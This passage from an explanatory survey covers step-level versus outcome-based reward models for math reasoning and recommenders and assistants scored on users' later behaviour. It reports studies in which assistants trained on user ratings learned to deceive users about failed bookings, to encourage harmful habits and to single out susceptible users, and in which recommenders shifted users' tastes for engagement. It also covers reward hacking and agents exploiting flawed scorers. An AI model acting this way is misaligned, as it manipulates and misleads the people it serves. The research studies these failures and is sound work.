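| "481 is prime" | 0.875 | 1 | Wrong |
| "10101 = 101² − 10²" | 0.25 | 1 | Correct |

The soft label is higher for the false step than for the true one, and the hard label is the same for both. No cutoff on the soft label classifies both steps correctly, because a cutoff below 0.25 accepts both, one above 0.875 rejects both, and one in between accepts the false step and rejects the true one.

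The soft label is accurate as a forecast, since the false claim does lead to the right answer more often when the completer finishes the solution. The difference of squares scores low for the same reason that opening the pump did: whoever carries on tends not to follow it up. The false claim scores well because the completer corrects it, just as the quick weld scored well because the technician fixed the leaks. But a student who reads "481 is prime" and stops there is left with the error.

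Eight rollouts also give only a rough estimate. If the completer succeeds from a correct step a quarter of the time, all eight rollouts will fail in 10 percent of cases, and the step's hard label will be 0. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore trains its scorer on the count, such as 2 successes in 8 tries, instead of treating 0.25 as the exact probability. Hard labels more often err by being too lenient. If the completer recovers from a mistake only 30 percent of the time, at least one of eight rollouts will succeed in 94 percent of cases, and the mistaken step's hard label will be 1.

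The term "process reward model" can refer to a scorer trained on either kind of label. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use it for a model that predicts whether a partial solution will end in the right answer, and others for a model that judges whether each step is correct.

With human labels, it is unclear how to rate the steps that follow an error. If a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the later algebra may be valid but use the wrong number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by labeling the whole solution up to a given step, so that everything after the first error counts as wrong. In most of the comparisons below, raters or scorers are asked to find the first error.

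### School problems in 2022

The first thorough comparison came from DeepMind. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. They measured how often its final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often the reasoning contained a mistake. For each problem the model wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. Here are some of their results:

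| Training | How they chose the solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
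| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as imitation did, but with more mistakes in the steps leading to them. In one solution, the model had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days. It multiplied by 2 because "there are 2 days in a day" and got the right answer.

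The method in the last row chooses steps by approval. At each step the model proposed 96 candidates, kept the one that the process reward model scored highest, and continued from it. This method got about as many answers right as training on outcome scores did, so judging one step at a time did not measurably reduce accuracy on these problems. The process reward model drew on more than human opinion, though. People had labeled only 1,560 solutions, so its training started from the parameters of the outcome reward model. The raters also saw a reference solution and the rest of the model's solution, which an overseer rating by foresight would not have.

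A reward model trained on outcomes judged reasoning steps fairly well. Uesato and colleagues trained it to predict, after every step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions matched human labels of the steps 85 percent of the time and its own training labels 77 percent of the time. They suspect that recognizing a correct step is simpler for the network than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

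### Finding the first error

On harder problems, solutions with the right answer often contain mistakes. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve language models, and experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. Among solutions with the right answer, the share containing a mistake was 3.5 percent on grade-school problems, 18.8 percent on competition problems from the MATH collection, and 51.8 percent on Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Rewarding final answers on the hardest problems would therefore reinforce flawed reasoning in about half of the rewarded solutions.

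A scorer does well on this benchmark if it finds the first error in flawed solutions and accepts sound ones. The F1 score combines the two accuracies and is low if either is low. The Math-Shepherd scorer got 31.5 out of 100, and a scorer the researchers trained on PRM800K's human labels got 56.5. Zheng and colleagues say rollout labels do badly partly because they depend on the particular model that finishes the solution, so they carry over poorly to steps that other models write. They also say that if flawed reasoning often reaches the right answer, its steps will often be labeled correct.

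The two scorers came from different projects, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to the labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran a cleaner comparison. They trained the same network, with 7 billion parameters, on labels from different sources. Besides rollouts and people, they used a larger language model that read each solution and judged its steps. They then tested each scorer on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions to problems from seven other tests:

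| Source of the labels | Labeled examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (their own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Larger model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data. For choosing solutions, the order of the last three rows was reversed, but the differences were small, and a simple majority vote did better than any scorer, at 66.2 percent.

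Each scorer did best on the test that resembled its training labels. Choosing from eight solutions rewards a scorer for predicting which one has the right answer, which is what rollouts measure. ProcessBench uses expert judgments, so it favors a scorer trained on human labels. The difference was clearest in solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. On these, the network trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found the error 3.8 percent of the time, and the one trained on human labels found it 38.2 percent of the time. Even with human labels, the scorer missed most of these errors, which should worry anyone who hopes to supervise reasoning this way.

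The judge and their own rollouts labeled the same 860,000 examples, so those two datasets differed only in their labels. The human labels covered a different set of solutions, all to problems from MATH. The network trained on human labels still did much better on Olympiad-level problems, scoring 44.3 on Omni-MATH against 19.8 for the one trained on rollouts. On grade-school problems, the network trained on rollouts scored higher, 74.0 against 68.2. On easy problems the completer fails mainly when something has really gone wrong, so its failures are informative.

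The two kinds of score also have to be combined differently. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, a whole solution can be judged by its worst step or by the product of its scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that neither method makes sense for a scorer trained on rollouts, because each of its scores already forecasts the final result. They found that the last step's score alone worked best for these scorers, but worked worse than the other two methods for scorers trained on judgments. Adding up rollout-based scores during training also counts the final result more than once, as adding up approval ratings does. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model with the rollout-based score after every step and trained it with PPO, which normally adds the rewards up. This still raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9 to 84.1 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for a single outcome-based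 reward at the end.

### Correcting rollout labels

Wang and colleagues reported that hard labels from rollouts agreed with human labels on 86 percent of 160 steps from grade-school problems, using four rollouts with a 70-billion-parameter completer. More rollouts lowered the agreement, probably because they gave the completer more chances to reach the right answer after a mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check on PRM800K's harder problems and found 61 to 67 percent agreement across seven completers. Larger completers were no better. A perfect completer would be useless for finding errors, since it could recover from any of them and every step would get a 1.

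In one example, a scorer trained on uncorrected rollout labels gave the false claim that 481 is prime a score of 88.9 out of 100. In another solution, the model correctly converted the base-3 number 212 to 23, and the same scorer gave that step only 40.3.

To correct the labels, Xie and colleagues had a language model read the successful rollouts. If a rollout succeeded only by explicitly revising the step being graded, it counted as a failure for that step. In the 481 example, all 7 successes would become failures. This removes the credit a step gets when somebody else repairs it, and a firm would need to do the same to stop Q^H from favoring the quick weld. The correction raised agreement with human labels for every completer, but only to between 67 and 71 percent.

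It doesn't help with correct steps that the completer can't follow up, because a failed rollout doesn't show whether the step or the completer was at fault. For these steps, the researchers trained a scorer, compared its scores with the labels, and replaced any label that differed too much from the score. They repeated this several times. The F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with raw rollout labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the second. Accuracy in choosing among eight solutions rose from 71.5 to 75.9 percent, about equal to a majority vote. The researchers used networks of at most 7 billion parameters and caution that the results may not hold for larger ones.

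Zhang and colleagues had found a simpler remedy. They kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge model put the first error in the same place, about 40 percent of the data. A scorer trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. With more data, filtered the same way, their final 7-billion-parameter scorer reached 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 percent in choosing among eight solutions, ahead of the majority vote. Rollouts and the judge therefore seem to make different mistakes, and a label that both support is more reliable than a label from either alone.

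### Work from 2026

Recent methods often combine judgment with outcomes. *GPRM* (2026) has a model judge whether a step is correct, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, and whether it still serves the original problem. The model therefore needs the finished solution, so using it to choose the next step requires first extending each candidate to a complete solution. This is similar to rating actions in hindsight or showing raters a simulated outcome.

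*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) uses rollouts to compare candidate steps that follow the same beginning, and prefers the steps from which a model is more likely to solve the problem. Rollouts are well suited to this comparison, and the paper does not use their success rates to decide whether a step is correct. A completer with 1.5 billion parameters estimated the likelihood of success about as accurately as one with 8 billion and was much faster. On hard tests, where the small model lagged far behind, the researchers switched to the model they were training.

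Some work uses neither rollouts nor human raters. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels a step by how much it changes a model's predicted probability of the right answer relative to wrong ones. This cuts the resources needed for labeling by more than 80 percent compared with rollouts, though the method still requires the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step labels on Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, so the labels don't depend on who would finish the proof or on what a rater believes.

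There is also a case for training without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge model to rate every step and then say whether the solution is correct, but rewards it only for the final verdict. The paper argues that if the judge has to follow the steps to get the verdict right, the reward will favor checking them carefully. This fits the 2022 finding that a reward model trained on outcomes had learned to recognize sound steps. The argument is weaker for Olympiad-level problems, where half of the solutions with right answers contain a flaw, and a judge that missed the flaw would still earn its reward.

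### Problems without an answer key

In mathematics, a solver can undo a false step without harm, which affects how far these comparisons apply to Q^H and approval. A completer given "481 is prime" can start again, whereas a sealant is hard to remove from a heating system. When damage is permanent, rollouts would give the harmful action a lower score, provided the recorded reward included the damage. Some of the leniency of rollout labels is therefore specific to mathematics.

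But final answers in mathematics are also unusually hard to cheat on, because developers can compare them with known solutions that the model cannot change. The nearest thing to reward hacking here is a right answer with bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues expect outcome and step feedback to differ more in other fields where bad behavior can help produce a good score, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied. The comparisons therefore provide little evidence about whether human judgment would stop a multi-step exploit of a flawed reward. MONA excludes step labels derived from outcomes to prevent such exploits.

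They may also overstate how good human judgment is. ProcessBench gave its expert labelers reference solutions because they became hesitant when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. Even so, about 30 percent of the solutions they labeled were discarded, mostly because too few experts agreed. An overseer rating an AI's plan for something new would have no reference solution and no colleagues whose agreement settled the rating.

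The continuation also makes mistakes at different steps than a person would. Someone who knows the difference of two squares would solve the problem from the step that scored 0.25 nearly every time, so with that person continuing, the step would score close to 1.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on the scores of a process reward model can exploit that network's systematic errors, a problem that approval was meant to reduce. People would notice some of this exploitation, but they can't rate every step, so developers train on the network's scores instead. Choosing each step separately does not prevent the problem, because the network can score a single step too highly.

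*FindTheFlaws* leaves open whether step supervision will work in fields such as medicine and law, where reasoning is less orderly and errors are more debatable. Researchers have begun to apply step supervision to agents that operate a computer. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) tests its scorer against human labels for individual steps, and trains agents on desktop tasks in which a script checks the final state of the machine. An agent might delete an unrelated file on its way to a correct spreadsheet. A script that examines only the spreadsheet would give full marks to that run and to every rollout from the deletion onward, while a person checking the steps could see the deletion and object.

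## Recommenders and chat assistants scored on users' later behavior

Unlike the right answer to a mathematics problem, people's wants and beliefs may change in response to a recommendation or a chat assistant's reply. A system that scores its actions by what people do later can therefore raise its scores by changing those people. In recommender systems and chat assistants, the control incentive on the human's later actions applies to real users.

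### Ranking videos by later engagement

YouTube's homepage shows several videos at once, called a *slate*, and the user picks one or none. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, developed SlateQ, which scores a slate by the engagement it leads to now and on later visits:

Q(s, A) = Σᵢ P(i | s, A) Q̄(s, i)

Here s describes the user, A is the slate, P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks video i, and Q̄(s, i) is the expected long-term engagement if they do. The formula assumes that what happens next depends only on the video the user picks. Without an assumption like this, the system would have to learn a separate value for every slate, and even 20 videos can form 1,140 different slates of three.

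For a live test, Ie and colleagues estimated Q̄ with SARSA. For each pair of consecutive homepage visits, the target was the engagement with the video the user clicked, plus a discounted average of the estimates for the videos on the slate YouTube actually showed at the second visit. The demonstrator is therefore a program, the recommender that produced the logs, and Q̄ is estimated on the assumption that this program keeps choosing the slates. The user is part of the environment, as the boiler was for the technician.

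The new system replaced the old system's prediction of immediate engagement with Q̄ and kept everything else the same, including the network's structure and inputs. For three weeks, a small share of users got its recommendations, while a control group got YouTube's highly tuned ranking by immediate engagement, a broader measure than clicks. The test group's sessions had consistently more engagement time, and the difference was statistically significant. The paper graphs the gain but does not state its size in the text.

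Ie and colleagues describe this as one-step policy improvement, which is accurate for the first model, since it learned the value of an existing policy and ranked greedily by that value. But YouTube retrains its models periodically, and each new model learns the value of the policy that produced the latest logs. If the later models learned from the test users' own visits, each retraining was another step of improvement. If the training data came from all of YouTube, nearly all of it reflected the old ranking, and the learned values stayed close to those of the original policy.

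They also ran simulations, which show how much further rounds might add. These are the average returns per session when the system built its slates by the same greedy method throughout:

| Recommender | Average return |
|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 |
| Immediate engagement only | 166.3 |
| One-step improvement with SARSA | 172.1 |
| Q-learning | 172.9 |

One step of improvement achieved 88 percent of Q-learning's gain over the short-sighted recommender, although the best version of Q-learning, which chose slates by exact optimization, reached 174.6. Both methods learned to recommend higher-quality items, which lengthened the sessions. When the simulated users did not choose items as the system assumed, SARSA scored about the same as a comparable version of Q-learning (166.8 against 166.5), because Q-learning exploits errors in the assumed behavior during training.

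### Systems deployed since then

Other companies have reported similar gains from counting later engagement. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a live test of a reinforcement learning system that ranked videos by their value over the whole session. Compared with ranking by the predicted chance of an immediate save, it increased the number of videos watched by 8.85 percent and the number watched for at least 10 seconds by 15.81 percent. The paper calls its baseline "one-step greedy", but the baseline isn't one-step improvement because its discount is zero.

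A more recent system at Pinterest comes closer to one-step improvement, though the paper doesn't use that term. Pinterest users who open an image, called a Pin, often go on to open a chain of related Pins. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) reward a recommendation for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, giving later ones less weight. Networks learn to predict this weighted sum from logged sessions, and the ranker adds the result to its predictions of immediate engagement. The paper presents this as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. In the terms used here, the method makes a Monte Carlo estimate of the value of the recommender that produced the logs, then moves partway toward the items with high values.

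In three- to four-week tests on 1.5 percent of Pinterest's traffic, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36 percent, total time in the app by 0.10 percent and weekly active users by 0.1 percent. The gains are small, but Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, search, related Pins and notifications.

Wang and colleagues launched a penalty for Pins that users open and abandon within a second. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but they hid harm to less active users, who over a longer period became less engaged and less likely to return. A brief look means different things for different people, and for less active users the change in behavior comes at about half a second. When the penalty used a separate threshold for each group, engagement increased in both, and users hid and reported fewer Pins.

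Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform, scores a short video partly by how long the user watches the videos after it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking*, found that this measure favors videos shown late in a session, because people who scroll that far tend to watch a lot anyway. They therefore compare each video only with others shown at a similar point in a session. They also give a video credit only for later videos related to it, such as those by the same author. Videos by the same author made up about 2 percent of the videos that followed but 15 percent of the time spent watching them.

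All these companies recorded engagement as the reward. Longer sessions and quicker returns may mean that people are enjoying themselves or that they find it hard to stop, and the scores are the same either way.

### Changing what users like

Suppose a user watches each cooking video for 5 minutes, and a recommender is choosing the next video, with ten more to follow. If it shows a conspiracy video, the user would watch for only 2 minutes, but their taste would change. From then on, they would watch each conspiracy video for 8 minutes and each cooking video for 3.

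A recommender that counts only immediate engagement shows the cooking video, which gets 5 minutes of viewing, over the conspiracy video, which gets 2. With all ten later videos included, the cooking video is worth 55 minutes. Under full reinforcement learning, the conspiracy video is worth 2 + 10 × 8 = 82 minutes, since the recommender will show only conspiracy videos afterwards. Under one-step improvement, its value depends on what the old recommender would have shown next. If that recommender gave such users conspiracy videos 60 percent of the time, the video is worth 2 + 10 × (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3) = 62 minutes, and the new system shows it. If it did so 10 percent of the time, the video is worth 37 minutes, and the new system shows the cooking video. The new system switches to the conspiracy video when the old rate is above 46 percent.

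The technician protected the firm from some exploits because she would seldom have completed them. An old recommender gives less protection, because its designers built it to show people more of what they have just watched. Fitting the values to old logs doesn't help much either, because the logs already include the effects of changed tastes, as they did with the system for choosing posts.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started all users near 130 degrees. At each of ten steps, the recommender showed a selection of items and the user chose one. The user's taste then moved toward preferences that would be easier to satisfy with the content the user expected to see. Users with tastes near 80 and 270 degrees chose less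 randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' tastes there.

To decide which changes in taste were suspicious, Carroll and colleagues asked how much the user would have valued the same items with different tastes. They used the tastes the user started with, and the "natural" tastes the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by natural tastes |
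|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, also trained on the other two measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but users gained nothing from what they watched, judged by their original tastes. It drove nearly everyone toward one region of the circle. The short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree, so a system that ignores the future can still change people. Training on the other two measures largely removed the problem but reduced engagement somewhat.

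Carroll and colleagues also trained a network to predict how users' tastes would change, using only logs of what users had seen and chosen. It overestimated the unpenalized long-horizon recommender's total across the three measures, predicting 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. But it still ranked that recommender far below the penalized one, so a company could use such a model to detect a harmful recommender before launching it.

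The researchers designed the simulation to make reinforcement learning act on the incentive, so it doesn't show how often real recommenders do. They did not test one-step improvement. In their simulation, as in the cooking example, the effect of one-step improvement would depend on how readily the old recommender catered to users whose tastes had changed.

### Simulating the rest of a conversation

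Chat assistants usually learn from ratings of single replies, which can discourage them from asking useful questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code but makes several wrong assumptions. The other asks which tool to use and how to handle errors. A language model that judged each reply for helpfulness preferred the first because it looked more complete.

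CollabLLM scores a reply by simulating the next two turns of the conversation three times, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and averaging the results. Each result combines success at the task, measured against a reference answer, with a penalty for length and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The reply that included questions scored much higher than the one that did not.

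For the first stage of training, GPT-4o played the assistant in the simulated conversations, and a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, learned from the replies that scored well. This is close to one-step improvement on a fixed demonstrator, with GPT-4o in the technician's place. In the second stage, the model being trained took part in the simulations itself, which is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. The figures below are for versions trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the better of two replies:

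| Assistant | Similarity to target document | Working code | Right answers in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| After the first stage | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| After the second stage | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Most of the improvement came in the first stage. On the document task, scoring one to three turns ahead also produced better assistants than immediate scoring did.

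Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with an assistant over at least eight turns. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6 percent more satisfied and spent 10.4 percent less time than those who used the original model. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The reference answers probably helped, because flattering the simulated user can't make a wrong solution count as correct, although it might raise the engagement rating.

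### Manipulation learned from users' ratings

When an assistant's reward is the user's own rating, it can get a higher reward by flattering the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with standard safety training, in four kinds of simulated conversation. A language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant on the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

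| Conversation | Turns | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about a harmful habit | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree with extreme views |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | 2 | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice about trying something harmful | 2 | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the assistant learned them even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement. It identified the susceptible users from their background information and behaved well with everyone else. In one variation, the only clue was the user's favorite color, and the assistant learned to use it.

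Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the models' results on safety tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking.

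Users in these experiments rated each reply immediately, before learning whether the flight was really booked or how the habit had affected them. The one-turn conversations had no later behavior to count. These results are therefore mostly evidence against a weak form of approval, in which the rater is also the person the assistant is trying to please. An independent overseer judging by foresight would probably not have approved of encouraging theft, and the filtering model did catch most such replies in the therapy and political settings. A score based on later results would have given a false booking confirmation a low value, because the user would have arrived without a ticket.

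The advice setting is partly evidence against Q^H too. The simulated user acted on the first reply, enjoyed the harmful activity and rated the second reply more highly. Training credited both replies with the average of the two ratings, so it rewarded the first reply for changing what the user did. Having a human adviser take over after the first reply would not have removed this incentive, because the user would still have carried out the harmful step and, after enjoying it, rated the adviser more highly.

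*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found a milder effect of immediate feedback in a model trained partly on users' "Love" reactions to messages. Many of the messages that received this reaction were affectionate farewells, and the model began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent when the reactions had a strong influence on training.

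### Whether a longer horizon makes manipulation more likely

The evidence on longer horizons is mixed. Counting more of the future increased the shift in users' tastes in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten turns and found no significant increase in harmful behavior, but training was unstable. They suspect their method was too weak and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves. Longer conversations did help the assistant identify susceptible users when their first messages gave little sign of susceptibility. It struggled to do so in a single turn but had no trouble in two.

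By contrast, Liang and colleagues made their shopping chatbot more honest by showing raters the outcome of a purchase. The difference seems to be that a chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, whereas a recommender can raise engagement by making users easier to engage. A longer horizon reduces the reward for misleading people when the later result is hard to influence, and increases it when the result is a change the system caused in the user.

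Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. This mode would learn from delayed outcomes, such as whether people regret a decision or make progress toward a goal, and users could ask it to act as a coach who challenges them. The researchers acknowledge that these outcomes are sparse, noisy and hard to trace to a particular reply, and that companies rarely follow up with users to observe them. They have not tried this kind of training. An assistant could also reduce reported regret by persuading someone that a bad decision was a good one.

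*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that training for immediate satisfaction can weaken people's skills, relationships and control over their own lives. For skills, the choice of continuation (what happens after the scored response) matters as much as the horizon. Suppose a student asks an assistant for help with one homework problem and has ten more to solve. If the assistant gives the answer, the student gets 1 point now and later solves 4 of the ten alone. If it explains the method, the student gets 0.8 points on average now and later solves 7 alone. With one point for each later problem solved, giving the answer is worth 5 points and explaining the method is worth 7.8.

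But if the records come from students who kept using an assistant that supplies answers, they get all ten later problems right whether the reply being scored was an answer or an explanation. The answer then scores 11 points and the explanation 10.8, so one-step improvement trains the assistant to give answers. To reward teaching, the developers would have to score replies by how well students later do without the assistant.
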